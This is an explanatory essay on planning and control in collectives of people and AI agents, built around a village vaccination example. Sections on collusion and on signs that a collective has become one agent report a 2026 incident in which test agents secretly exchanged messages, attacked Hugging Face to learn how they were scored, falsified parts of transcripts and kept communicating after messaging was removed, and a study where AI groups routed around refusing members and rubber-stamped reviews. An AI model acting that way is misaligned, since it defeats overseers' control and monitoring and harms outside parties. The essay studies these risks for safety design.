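Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* lists similar failures among AI agents that piloted simulated helicopters in demonstrations and exercises in 1995 and 1996. In one, a scout flew ahead of its company and crashed into a hillside, and the other helicopters waited indefinitely for its report. In another, only the scout survived the journey, but it scouted the position anyway and then waited for the rest of the company. In a third, one pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle but did not tell the others, who planned an unnecessary detour around it.

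The third pilot could have avoided the problem by reporting what it had done. The crashed scout could not report anything. The theory does not cover this case, because Levesque and colleagues assume for simplicity that members can always tell the others what they discover. A group therefore also needs a way to notice when an expected message has not arrived.

Tambe first tried to write a special rule for each failure, but new failures kept turning up. STEAM, the program that replaced those rules, gave every agent about 300 general rules for teamwork. The agents keep an explicit record of the team's goals, monitor one another's performance and reassign a role when its holder fails. They also weigh the burden of sending each message against the confusion that silence might cause. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) argue that team members accept this kind of extra work because it helps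 the joint work withstand certain failures and misunderstandings.

For the vaccination campaign, a short report from each team every evening would be enough if it gave the number of people vaccinated and the number still waiting. If a report has not arrived by an agreed time, the officer calls the team. If nobody answers, the officer treats that day's work as unfinished and warns the depot before anyone takes truck 1 to the workshop.

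### Repairing the plan or starting again

Once the others know about a problem, they can repair the existing plan or make a new one from the current situation. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, in *Plan stability*, compared the two approaches in 2006 and found that repair was more efficient and kept more of the old plan. They called this second property stability, a term that they borrowed from control theory, according to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025). The usual way to measure it is to count the differences between the plans:

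distance = |old \ new| + |new \ old|

The distance between the original plan and the revised one is the number of steps that the change removes plus the number that it adds. A smaller distance means the plan is more stable.

In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of handling the loss of a flight, hotel or attraction from a travel itinerary. In the first, an LLM extracted the traveller's requirements and a solver built a new itinerary without regard to the old one. In the second, a classical repair program replaced the part of the plan containing the failed step and, if that didn't work, moved on to a larger part. In the third, an LLM edited individual items. The table shows the results with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the LLM.

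| | New plan | Classical repair | LLM edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disruption: success | 97.0% | 96.8% | 87.8% |
| One disruption: share of old plan kept | 65% | 93% | 93% |
| Two or three disruptions: success | 93.0% | 89.0% | 67.0% |
| Two or three disruptions: share of old plan kept | 57% | 87% | 86% |

After a single disruption, classical repair was as successful as replanning and changed one item on average instead of more than six. Replanning did better after several disruptions at once, partly because the repair program ran out of time in 12 of the 200 cases. The LLM's edits failed most often when a flight, a hotel and an attraction all became unavailable at once, succeeding in 19 of 50 cases. This fits the AMBIPOM experiments, in which LLMs handled structural changes better when they rewrote the whole plan. Small repairs seem to work well when a program can widen their scope as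 needed.

However, replanning does not have to change so much. The solver in this experiment was not instructed to stay close to the old itinerary, and one that penalized each change would probably keep more of it. The trips also had not started, so every alternative was still available.

A theoretical paper by Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, works out when a repaired plan is worth keeping although a new one would be better. In the model, every change to the plan has a price σ, because other people have relied on the old version. Repair is the better choice if

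σ ≥ (Δ + c_R − c_P) / (n(δ_P − δ_R))

where Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is than the best new one, and c_R and c_P are the costs of repairing and replanning. n is the number of steps left, and δ_R and δ_P are the numbers of changes per step that repairing and replanning would make. The bottom of the fraction is therefore the number of changes that repair avoids. In Yuan and colleagues' cases with one disruption, that was about 5.6. If a new itinerary were worth $56 more and both took equal effort to produce, repair would be the better choice only if each change cost the people affected at least $10.

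As AI reduces the effort of planning, c_P falls towards zero. Tewari proves that if changing the plan also carries no penalty, the agent's best policy is to replan at every disturbance, however small. When planning takes no effort, the only reason left to keep a plan is that others depend on it. In a collective they do, so constant replanning would be a nuisance. The depot's AI system might produce a new schedule in seconds, but the council can't tell every family in C about it that quickly.

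The shape of the plan matters too. If one randomly chosen step fails, the average number of steps that somebody has to recheck, including the failed one, is

α = 1 + R/n

where R is the number of pairs of steps in which one depends on the other, directly or through steps in between. Suppose that each team's work on one day depends on its work the day before. The plan then has eight steps in two chains, one of three days and one of five, so R = 3 + 10 = 13 and α is about 2.6. If one team did all eight days in a row, α would be 4.5. Team 1's trouble came on the last day of its chain, so little else needs rechecking apart from the truck's service.

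Repair thus suits shallow damage to a plan that many people rely on, and replanning suits deep damage or a plan that nobody has acted on yet. Repeated repairs can also make a plan harder to change, which Tewari calls "patch debt", and at some point replanning takes less work than another repair. Tewari tested these results only in computer calculations, and the model has a single agent, so it doesn't cover cases where another agent refuses a change.

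### Fifty people in village A

On the evening of day 3, the parties still have 350 people to vaccinate, 50 in A and 300 in C. Truck 1 is unavailable, and truck 2 is available for two more days, which is enough for 300 people. No new plan can reach everyone within the existing limits, so the parties have to loosen a limit or leave some people unvaccinated.

Each distance in this table is the number of changes to the schedule's four remaining entries, which are team 2's two days in C and truck 1's two days in the workshop.

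| Possible repair | Whose consent it needs | What it disturbs | Reached by day 5 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 finishes A on day 4, and the service moves to days 5 and 6 | Officer and depot | The workshop's schedule and any booking for truck 1 on day 6 | 1,200 | 3 |
| Team 1 returns to A on day 6 | Officer (for the deadline) and depot (for truck 1) | Any other plans for team 1 or its truck on day 6 | 1,150 | 1 |
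| Team 2 leaves C for A on day 4 and returns on day 5 | Officer | C, where 150 people miss their turn | 1,050 | 2 |
| Nobody goes back to A | Officer | No other step | 1,150 | 0 |

Doing nothing is the most stable option, so stability can't be the only aim. The first repair departs furthest from the original plan, but it is the only one that reaches everyone in time. All its changes involve truck 1 or that truck's team, so they mainly affect the depot, which can refuse them.

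Sending team 2 to A is the worst choice, because it gives up 150 vaccinations in C to gain 50 in A. It also breaks the rule that a team stays until its village is finished. The officer could still order it without asking the council, because under the agreed roles the council can veto only trips on a closed road. A party can rely heavily on a step it has no authority over, so the right to hear about a change should extend to parties that cannot block it.

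The officer can also ask for less time than the first row shows. Two nurses can vaccinate 100 people a day, so they need only half a day for the remaining 50, and truck 1 could be in the workshop by the afternoon of day 4. The depot's AI system may be able to grant half a day much more easily than a whole day. If it refuses, the officer can use day 6 instead, provided that truck 1 is free and the 50 people can safely wait.

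### Planning and working in turns

The research system *Cocoa* lets a person and an AI agent move back and forth between planning and carrying out the plan. Its designers first studied how nine doctoral students planned their research. The students wanted help with finding and understanding papers but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves. Cocoa therefore lets the user assign each step to the agent or keep it, and change the assignment as the work proceeds. The steps run one at a time or in sequence, and the agent pauses at any step the user has kept.

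If a user's edit to one step means the later steps no longer fit, Cocoa detects this and asks the user before replanning them. The user then chooses among several ways to continue. If the agent produces no result for a step, Cocoa alerts the user and asks them to do the step instead. This alert is a simple version of the duty to notify.

In a laboratory study, 16 researchers used both Cocoa and a chat assistant that ran on the same model, GPT-4o, for tasks from their own projects. They found the agent easier to steer in Cocoa and no harder to use. Seven researchers then used Cocoa for a week and valued being able to alternate between planning and execution. Both studies were small, and users who disliked the result of a task such as a literature search could run it again, which a health officer cannot do with day 3.

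Staff wrote a new plan every Martian day for each of NASA's rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed on Mars in January 2004. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes MAPGEN, the software that helped them. During the main mission, they had 19.5 hours to study the latest data, choose scientific aims, draw up a plan and prepare the commands. The scientists asked for more observations than the rover could make, so that none of its capacity would go unused. A human planner then built the schedule with MAPGEN and defended it at a meeting, where scientists and mission specialists could criticise it before approving it.

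MAPGEN could plan the whole day automatically, but the human planners rarely used this feature. The resulting plans contained nearly as many observations as possible, but the planners found them hard to explain at the meeting, and the software lacked some of the scientists' preferences. They preferred to add a few observations at a time and check each result. When they moved an activity, MAPGEN adjusted the activities that depended on it and otherwise changed the schedule as little as possible. This stability was useful because people had to understand the plan well enough to take responsibility for it.

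According to *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*, staff were still using MAPGEN every day more than two years into the mission. This shows that the arrangement was practical, but not how much better it was than other ways of planning. The rover teams sent new commands every day, which gave them a natural time to reopen the plan. The vaccination teams could reopen theirs each evening.

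### When to reopen the plan and who may change it

Between the evening reviews, the parties should reopen the plan only for reasons that they agreed beforehand:

- A party reports that its step has become impossible or pointless, or that somebody has already done it.
- An expected report is missing and nobody can reach the party that owes it.
- A fact behind a hard constraint changes, such as the date when the road opens.
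- The work falls behind by more than the slack in the plan. This plan has no slack, so even one missed person is enough.

Anyone who proposes a new schedule after work has begun should show that it is enough of an improvement to justify the trouble to everyone who has relied on the current one.

A party may change a step on its own if no other party's step depends on it. For example, Team 1 can decide which street in A to visit first, but not when to return truck 1. Any party may also stop its own work at once if continuing would be dangerous, such as when a driver finds the road flooded. It must then tell the others immediately, and it may not give them new tasks to make up for the lost work.

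For all other changes, silence should not count as consent, and the current plan should stand until every party whose consent is needed has agreed. If the depot has not answered by the time truck 1 has to leave A, the team drives back that evening, the truck goes in for its service, and the officer starts looking for a way to reach the last 50 people on day 6.

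## How control differs from control of a single agent

If the manufacturer recalled the vaccine on day 4, the campaign would have to stop at once. With a unified agent in charge, a single order would be enough, provided the agent obeyed. In the collective, the officer can stop the work by calling the teams back, and the depot's AI system can stop it by recalling the trucks. Suppose the single order and each of these two attempts work 90% of the time, and the two attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of the two works is 1 − 0.1² = 99%, compared with 90% for the single order.

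The collective has this advantage because the campaign needs both the officer's teams and the depot's trucks. If two members could each carry on without the other, both would have to stop for the campaign to end, and the chance of that is only 0.9² = 81%. For twenty such members, it is about 12%. A collective can therefore be easier to control than a unified agent or much harder, depending on how its members divide the work.

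### The open agency model

Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, an essay from early 2023, argues that people should give large tasks to an organisation of AI systems with separate roles. The work would go roughly as follows:

1. People state a goal, and several generative models (models that produce text or other output in response to a prompt) propose plans for it.
2. Other systems criticise and compare the plans, which helps people to choose one. Most plans go no further than this.
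3. Different agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a bounded task, a schedule and a budget.
4. Independent monitors check the results, and people revise the plan.

For the vaccination campaign, the planning models might propose several of the 24 possible schedules. One critic would check them against the state of the road and another against the truck dates, and the officer would choose from those that passed both checks. A separate system would then book each truck for fixed days and do nothing else.

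Drexler contrasts this arrangement with a unified agent:

| | Unified agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Inside the agent | Prompts that people give to planning models |
| Plans | Inside the agent, and in effect perhaps secret | Several proposals, which independent critics compare |
| Correction | The agent may defend its goal against change | A planning model responds to a new goal as to any other prompt |
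| Transparency | Nobody else may be able to read the plan | Planners write the plan out for others to carry out |
| Power seeking | An open-ended goal may motivate secret plans to gain power | Each task has limits on time and money |
| People's role | Perhaps one chance to set the goals of a dominant agent | Continuing direction of many systems |

If the officer extended the deadline to six days, for example, a planning model would write a new schedule, because it would have no stake in the old one. At least the system that will carry out the plan must be able to read it. People often can too, and Drexler suggests rejecting poorly explained plans.

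Drexler recommends this model for jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug, which need many skills over a long time. A single agent may be efficient and harmless for narrow tasks with quick decisions, such as driving a car or playing a board game.

The model describes roles, and one large AI model could fill several of them. This saves effort, but a critic that is a copy of the planner may miss the same flaws the planner does. Drexler also assumed that LLMs are not agents with their own goals. Developers have since built agents around LLMs, so a planning model may have goals besides the one in its prompt.

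### Dividing one agent and joining several

An agent needs four things, which can come from different sources. Someone making tea has a goal (a cup of tea), situational awareness (knowing where the kettle is), planning capacity (deciding to go downstairs and boil water) and implementation capacity (hands and legs).

People often rely on others for situational awareness, planning or implementation. A coach supplies planning to a client who describes the situation. A doctor who runs tests and prescribes treatment for the patient to follow at home supplies situational awareness as well. Someone who builds a website for an employer supplies implementation and some planning, perhaps without knowing why the company wants the site. The executor of a will supplies everything except the goal.

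An open agency divides goals, knowledge, planning and action among its components. In the vaccination collective, each party has all four. The depot's AI system has the goal of keeping its trucks in working order, has a record of their service dates, plans their bookings, and can release them or hold them back. The depot would still have its trucks and its own plans for them if it left the collective, whereas a planning model has nothing left to do once the officer removes it from an open agency. The officer can replace a component that performs badly, but has to negotiate with a party that does.

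A planner can also have motives of its own. It can plan for a goal without sharing it, as a homeowner does when working out how a burglar would break in. But training a system to plan well might also give it goals, or its developers might build some in. A depot system that wrote the whole schedule might favour dates that suit its workshop. In a collective, the other members at least know that the depot has this interest and can check whether its drafts favour those dates.

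Control also depends on the rules and software that pass information between members, often called scaffolding. Whoever decides which messages reach which member can exclude a member from the planning without taking away its formal rights.

### Speed, cost and the limits of choosing

In the comments below Drexler's essay, one reader doubted that an organisation with people in it could decide fast enough to defend against a hostile AI. Another replied that AI critics could compare plans automatically, using a model of what people want, so the system could run in real time. This answers the objection but makes the design less appealing, because if nobody reads the plans, control depends on the critics being good and independent of the planners. The vaccination parties have an evening to decide, so they don't have to give up human review for speed.

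The same reader's rough guess was that this would take perhaps 10 to 20 times the hardware needed to run a single system, because other models would check each answer. Yang and Shi's groups did use 5.5 times a single agent's typical computation when they had no limit. The reader thought the extra hardware worthwhile wherever the user would have to answer for any harm. Drexler argues that putting all the roles into one opaque process would also be expensive, but gives no measurements.

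A third objection is that people can express little by choosing. Picking one proposal out of four billion conveys only about 32 bits, because 2³² is about 4.3 billion, while a detailed proposal contains thousands of bytes. If people instead compared the same four billion proposals in pairs, and the planner learned from every answer, their choices would convey two billion bits.

Nobody could read that many proposals, but the same point applies to small plans. Choosing one of three drafts conveys log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The two facts about the road and truck 1 reduced 24 schedules to one, so they conveyed log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. People therefore have more control over a plan if they can state conditions and correct drafts than if they can only choose among drafts.

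### Budgets, collusion and the charge of caricature

The first reader also argued that the parts of an open agency would be under great pressure to win larger budgets, even if each was mostly well behaved. The reply was that there is strong pressure in the other direction, because every deceptive answer leaves a record, other models answer the same question, and people will stop using a model that they catch lying. The first reader answered that the worry was about the system as a whole, not lies by any one member. None of the replies shows that a group of honest members will limit its overall demands.

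Separate systems also give little protection if they act together. Suppose two critics each miss a dangerous plan 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. If their errors are as correlated as those of the LLM forecasters in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (0.77), both miss it about 8% of the time under the simple model used earlier for drafts. This happens without the critics communicating, and deliberate collusion could be worse. The defender of open agencies proposed using many models with little shared background and clearing their short-term memory after each session.

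An incident in July 2026 showed that agents may not stay separate just because their developer intends it. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills, and each was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal model, so they had far more in common than the proposal requires.

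The incident also weakens the argument about power seeking, because limits on each agent do not limit a group whose members can pool their remaining budgets. Each agent had a bounded task and a budget, but some recruited others that had little budget left and persuaded them to risk failing their own tasks for the group's benefit.

One reader accused Drexler of caricaturing unified agents. A developer can give a single agent a deadline and a budget, or make it write down its plans. Advanced AI will probably have several components in any case, and systems with many components can defend their goals stubbornly, as corporations and totalitarian regimes do. Interpreting each component would not be enough, because somebody would still have to interpret the whole system.

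Much of this criticism is right. Bounded tasks and written plans are safeguards that either design can have, so they don't favor an open agency. But a single agent has no second party to hold it to a limit. A unified agent that controls the trucks and keeps their calendar can overrun the calendar, whereas if the depot holds the trucks, the officer can't keep truck 1 for another day without the depot's consent. This advantage depends on the depot being able to refuse in practice.

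### What a written plan can reveal

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models that predict text better are also better at reasoning without writing it out. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

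A written plan must still specify what each system is to do, or the others could not carry it out, but it need not include the reasons. "Truck 1 returns on the evening of day 3" is equally clear whether the depot's system scheduled the return for servicing or because it has promised the truck to another customer. If the system can settle on a schedule without writing out its reasoning, the other parties can't rely on the text to show its motive. They can still verify the steps and ask for evidence from outside the model, such as the workshop's confirmation of the service date.

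The reader who complained of caricature had similarly argued in 2023 that developers would have to examine the model's internal activity while it produced a plan, as well as the written plan itself. That applies to an open agency's planning model as much as to a unified agent.

### AI organisations compared with single agents

For some models, groups of AI agents were less aligned than single agents in the most direct test of Drexler's hope that separate roles would make imperfectly aligned AI systems safer. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with groups built from the same model on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethical behaviour.

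In ten tasks, a consultancy had to write a proposal for a client. Each scenario drew on a real enforcement action by a US federal agency. The AI managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and one of them wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and instructions to simulate their discussion. In the other two tasks, a software team built a program to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

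For the consultancy tasks, a panel of LLM judges rated each proposal from 1 to 7 on business value and, separately, on how well it followed Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, groups scored higher than single agents on business goals on average across all 12 tasks, but lower on adherence to their guidelines. On the ten consultancy tasks, the groups' adherence score was 2.92 points lower. This was partly because single agents refused more often and a refusal got full marks for ethics. Without refusals, the gap was 2.27 points.

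People also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agents 0.72 for ethics and the groups 0.38. Only one person rated each proposal, so the study can't show how much raters would have agreed.

In one task, a bank wanted more profit from lending and pointed out that poorer households and some minority communities brought in the most revenue. A single agent refused to target them and proposed fairer products. It scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business value. A group proposed looking for customers in low-income postal areas and preparing documents to defend the policy to regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business value.

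Shen and colleagues use the transcripts to identify several reasons for the gap. Dividing the work narrowed each agent's view. Agents that made financial projections or searched the web tended to ignore the proposal's ethics, while a single agent saw the whole problem. Agents that refused to take part had little effect, because the others stopped emailing them and carried on. Agents also tended to help one another. When one suggested something unethical, others often added a caveat instead of rejecting it.

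Review did not solve the problem. In the software team, coding agents had to get one another's approval, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. In one run, one agent promised in the documentation to reduce misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked the articles most likely to be misinformation first. Of the group's top 50 articles, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% in the corresponding single-agent run. Shen and colleagues write that simple review does not close the gap in general, but they give no separate figures for this claim.

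The instructions for that task set a limit of 5% misinformation, so even the single agent failed by a wide margin. A program could have checked this hard constraint against the labelled articles. The run is a good reason to test the finished product with a verifier, whether one agent or ten produced it.

### How the results varied by model

With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in two of the three settings. The figures below show how far the groups' adherence fell below the single agents', on a scale from 0 to 1.

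| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendation | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In the consultancy, 0.05 corresponds to about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. In the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better than its predecessor both alone and in groups, but the difference between behavior alone and behavior in groups stayed the same. A better-behaved model can therefore make a better-behaved group, though not reliably.

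Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as Opus 4.1's, while the two OpenAI models had no overall gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a group. GPT-5-mini was often less effective in a group because its agents failed to send emails in the right format. Neither OpenAI model was trained on Anthropic's constitution, so Shen and colleagues also graded them against OpenAI's published guidelines and found differences in only some scenarios.

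They also varied the organisation, sampling 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 members and different structures. The structure made little difference. Ethics scores rose with the share of members that had ordinary instructions rather than ones to ignore ethics. Changing who reports to whom is therefore unlikely to be enough to fix such a group.

These groups contained no people. Every member was a copy of the same model, all of them worked toward one goal, and none had a resource that the others needed. A member that refused could not stop anything, so the group lost little by ignoring it. The depot's AI system is in a much stronger position, because the campaign has no other trucks. The study gives good reason to doubt that an objection will have any effect when the objector has nothing to withhold, but it does not show that collectives with real vetoes behave worse than single agents.

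### Signs that a collective has become one agent

A collective has in effect become one agent when refusals by its members no longer count, and the goal, plan and actions belong to the group. This is a stricter standard than List and Pettit's, by which a group can start to become an agent just by keeping its judgments consistent. It suggests four practical signs:

| Sign | Example in the vaccination plan | Evidence |
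|---|---|---|
| The others route around refusals | The depot refuses to release truck 1, and the officer gets the workshop to hand it over anyway | Experiments by Shen and colleagues, with AI members only |
| Nobody can replace or stop a member | The depot's owner switches its system off, and the other parties start a copy | One incident, with mixed results |
| Goals outlast the task | The campaign ends, but the group keeps the trucks and looks for more villages | Partial, from the same incident |
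| Outsiders cannot read the plan | The parties' messages make sense only to them | Indirect, from the same incident |

The first sign, which has the best evidence, is that the group goes ahead with what a member refused, using a route that avoids asking that member. Planning around a refusal is different. If the depot won't release truck 1 for day 4, the officer can ask for day 6 or leave 50 people unvaccinated, and both respect the refusal. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent in the July incident that judged the activity malicious and declined to take part, but the attack went ahead without it.

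The evidence on stopping a group of agents is mixed. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed its agents' ability to post messages in early July, and that agents then found another way to communicate. But Wijk and colleagues trace the main new channel to agents that OpenAI launched later, so these may have been newcomers rediscovering a method rather than one group defending itself. Activity dropped sharply after many runs ended, including those of all the central coordinators the investigators had identified. However, the agents had by then found little that was useful to them, which may also explain the drop.

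It is often useful for a team to be able to replace its members, as with Tambe's simulated helicopters, but the team becomes harder to stop if it also replaces members that somebody has switched off on purpose. The parties should therefore agree on who may authorise a replacement. If the depot's owner shuts down the depot's system, the officer should ask the owner for another contact instead of starting a copy of the system.

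On the third sign, the commentary *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* describes agents that helped their "peers" even when this did nothing for their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents also arranged for information to reach the group after their own runs had ended. The group's project therefore outlasted some members' tasks, but nobody has shown that it would have continued after the whole test ended.

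The investigators also had trouble working out what the group had planned, although they had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning. Messages were hard to understand without a lot of context, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, even though it was one of the two models involved in the attack. Unreadable records are a weak sign by themselves, because a badly organised collective can produce them too.

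Nobody has tested whether the four signs together distinguish a collective from a unified agent. But the parties can hold a drill to look for the first two before they depend on the answer. The depot's system could refuse a harmless booking without warning, and the officer could see whether the schedule changed. The system's owner could also switch it off for an hour to see whether the others notice, wait and ask, or instead carry on as if it had agreed.

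## Who answers for a plan that many parties made

Suppose nobody noticed that the merged schedule booked team 2 in villages B and C at once on days 4 and 5. By day 4, team 2 would already be working in C and would have to stay until it finished. Nobody would go to B, where 300 people would miss their vaccinations and some might fall ill. Their families would want to know who was to blame. The council had only rescheduled the visit to C because a road was closed, the depot's AI system had only rescheduled the visit to B because a truck was in the workshop, and the officer had only accepted two sensible proposals.

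### Four questions about responsibility

The families could be asking who caused the outcome, who had authority over the step that went wrong, who must explain it, or who must pay or face punishment. Each question can have a different answer. Drawing on the work of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes between causing an event, having tasks or duties that come with a role, being liable to a legal penalty, and being morally responsible. Authority and the duty to explain usually come with a role.

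A common test of causation is whether the harm would have happened anyway. By that test, the depot's system did not cause the failure in B, because if it had left B with team 1, truck 1 would have been in the workshop and still nobody would have reached the village. Porter and colleagues suggest a test that handles such cases better, in which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. Here, it was sufficient that B was team 2's job alone and that team 2 was in C. The depot's edit produced the first condition, the council's edit produced the second, and the officer put both into the plan, so all three helped to cause the failure. That alone does not make them blameworthy, because Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility and legal liability.

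The officer had authority over the merged schedule and would have to explain it. But only the council could explain the road dates, and only the depot could explain the service dates. Who pays would depend on the law and any contracts between the parties, and it might be an insurer that had no part in the planning.

An AI system can cause harm and can have tasks, but Porter and colleagues assume that it cannot be legally or morally responsible. They write that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, and that AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose to act differently. If this is right, the depot has to answer for what its system refuses or accepts, even though the system is a party to the planning.

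### Too many candidates, or none

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging each person by what they contributed and whether they had a good excuse, such as ignorance that was not their fault. He rejected both blaming only the person at the top and blaming the whole group.

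In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap", in which there may be nobody to blame, rather than too many candidates as in Thompson's problem. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. If people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control, then nobody is responsible for that behaviour.

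Joint revision makes both problems worse. Every round can add contributors, and a harmful step may have no author. An inquiry that examined the council's and the depot's edits separately would find nothing wrong with either. If an LLM rewrites the whole plan and makes unrequested changes, as in the AMBIPOM experiments, the officer may also have to answer for lines that no person wrote and perhaps no person read.

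The officer could have predicted that two separately made edits might clash, even though they could not have predicted exactly which edits the depot's system would propose. Testing the merged schedule would have revealed the double booking in seconds. This narrows the responsibility gap, because someone who skips an easy check for a known kind of error cannot reasonably claim as an excuse that the particular error was unpredictable.

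### Who should answer

Responsibility can be assigned in advance in several ways, but a fair arrangement should hold people responsible only for what they could have understood and stopped.

The simplest arrangement is to name one person, here the officer, to answer for the whole plan. The families then know whom to ask, and the officer has a strong reason to check the schedule before approving it. This is fair for a schedule of two teams and five days, because the officer can read all of it in a minute and can stop it by withholding approval.

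Naming one person as the owner of a plan becomes unfair as plans grow. According to Porter and colleagues, a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. One of their examples of an unrealistic role is having to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly. An officer who had to approve thousands of machine-made options in an hour would be in much the same position. If that officer were named as the owner, the families would be blaming someone who could not have prevented the harm.

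Responsibility can instead follow the rights the parties agreed on before drafting, so that the council answers for the road and the depot for the trucks. Each understands its own subject and can veto a step that gets it wrong. But the double booking of team 2 was not a mistake about the road or the trucks, so neither the council nor the depot would answer for it. Somebody must therefore be responsible for testing the combined plan. If the officer has that job, the officer is to blame for missing the double booking, but not for a wrong road date from the council.

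A third option is to hold organisations responsible. A health service or a transport company can pay compensation and change its procedures, and it will usually still exist when an inquiry publishes its findings. Fourie describes Peter French's argument that a corporation's structure and decision-making rules combine the acts of individuals into a decision of the corporation itself. Critics such as Velasquez reply that only the members act. In practice, taxpayers or shareholders who knew nothing about the plan may bear the cost of a fine, while the people who made the decision never have to explain it.

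Fourie also reports Virginia Held's view that a random collection of people cannot be morally responsible but a collective with a decision procedure can. The three parties have a decision procedure, so on this view the collective might be responsible for the double booking. That would suit an error that no one party caused alone, but it would not help the families much, because the collective ends with the campaign and has no money or legal existence. Its members have both, and any of them could have stopped the plan. But an organisation may fail to understand a plan if a crucial fact known to one of its employees never reaches the people who are planning.

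### A legal entity for a group of AI agents

All three arrangements depend on somebody being able to tell which party did what. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that this will often be impossible with AI agents, which can copy themselves, merge and vanish. In their invented example, a man in 2030 lets an AI agent speed up his home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults AI systems from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved the connection.

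Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law needs. "Thin" identity connects each action by an AI system to a human. "Thick" identity separates AI agents from one another, as lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that did the harm.

They propose the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its official acts would need a digital certificate, which the AI agent in charge could pass on to others with limited permissions. The certificate provides thin identity by linking the A-corp to its owners. Thick identity is supposed to emerge from self-interest. AI agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so those in charge of an A-corp would share control only with agents that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would run out of resources and disappear.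 The rest would obey the law because paying damages would take resources they needed.

The owners would be liable only for harm they could reasonably have prevented, so the proposal includes a version of the test of understanding and stopping. The claim about incentives is weaker because it is a forecast about a market that does not yet exist. An AI agent might obey the law only until it was strong enough to ignore it, and AI agents that controlled more and more property might gradually take power from people. Like an ordinary company, an A-corp could also have too little money to compensate anyone.

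The vaccination plan doesn't need an A-corp, because the depot has one AI system and everyone knows who owns it. An A-corp would be more useful if bookings came from a changing group of agents like those in the July 2026 incident.

### Keeping a decision record

Whichever arrangement the parties choose, they need a record of who proposed, changed, checked and approved each step, what information they had at the time, and which objections they overruled. Each AI system in the record should have a named person who answers for it. For the depot, this is the fleet manager.

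The table contains three entries from the vaccination plan. The first two assume that the depot's system makes its edit to the council's schedule and so finds the schedule that works. The third assumes that on the evening of day 3 the depot grants the officer an extra half-day with truck 1.

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version** | 1 to 2, before day 1 | 2 to 3, before day 1 | 3 to 4, evening of day 3 |
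| **Change** | Team 2 visits C on days 3–5 | Team 2, not team 1, visits B, on days 1 and 2 | Team 1 finishes A on the morning of day 4 |
| **Proposed by** | Council | Depot's AI system | Officer |
| **Entered by** | Officer | Officer | Officer |
| **Information used** | Road to C closed on days 1 and 2 (council's roadworks calendar) | Truck 1 in the workshop on days 4 and 5 (depot's service calendar) | 50 people waiting in A, two nurses available (team 1's evening report) |
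| **Checked by** | Verifier, without the service dates | Verifier, with all known facts | Verifier, and the workshop by phone |
| **Approved by** | Officer | Officer, and fleet manager for truck 2 | Officer, and fleet manager for truck 1 |
| **Objections overruled** | None | Council doubted truck 2's refrigeration. Officer relied on the depot's assurance and ordered a temperature reading every evening | Workshop said the service would run into day 6. Fleet manager accepted the delay |

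The first entry shows that version 2 passed its check only because nobody had yet supplied the service dates. An inquiry that saw only the final schedule could not know this. If the vaccine in truck 2 spoiled on day 4, the second entry would show that the council had raised the risk and why the officer had gone ahead. The evening readings would show whether the officer had any warning.

For the merged schedule that failed, the record would have listed version 1 as the starting point for both edits. A reader could have seen that neither author knew about the other's edit and that nobody checked the result.

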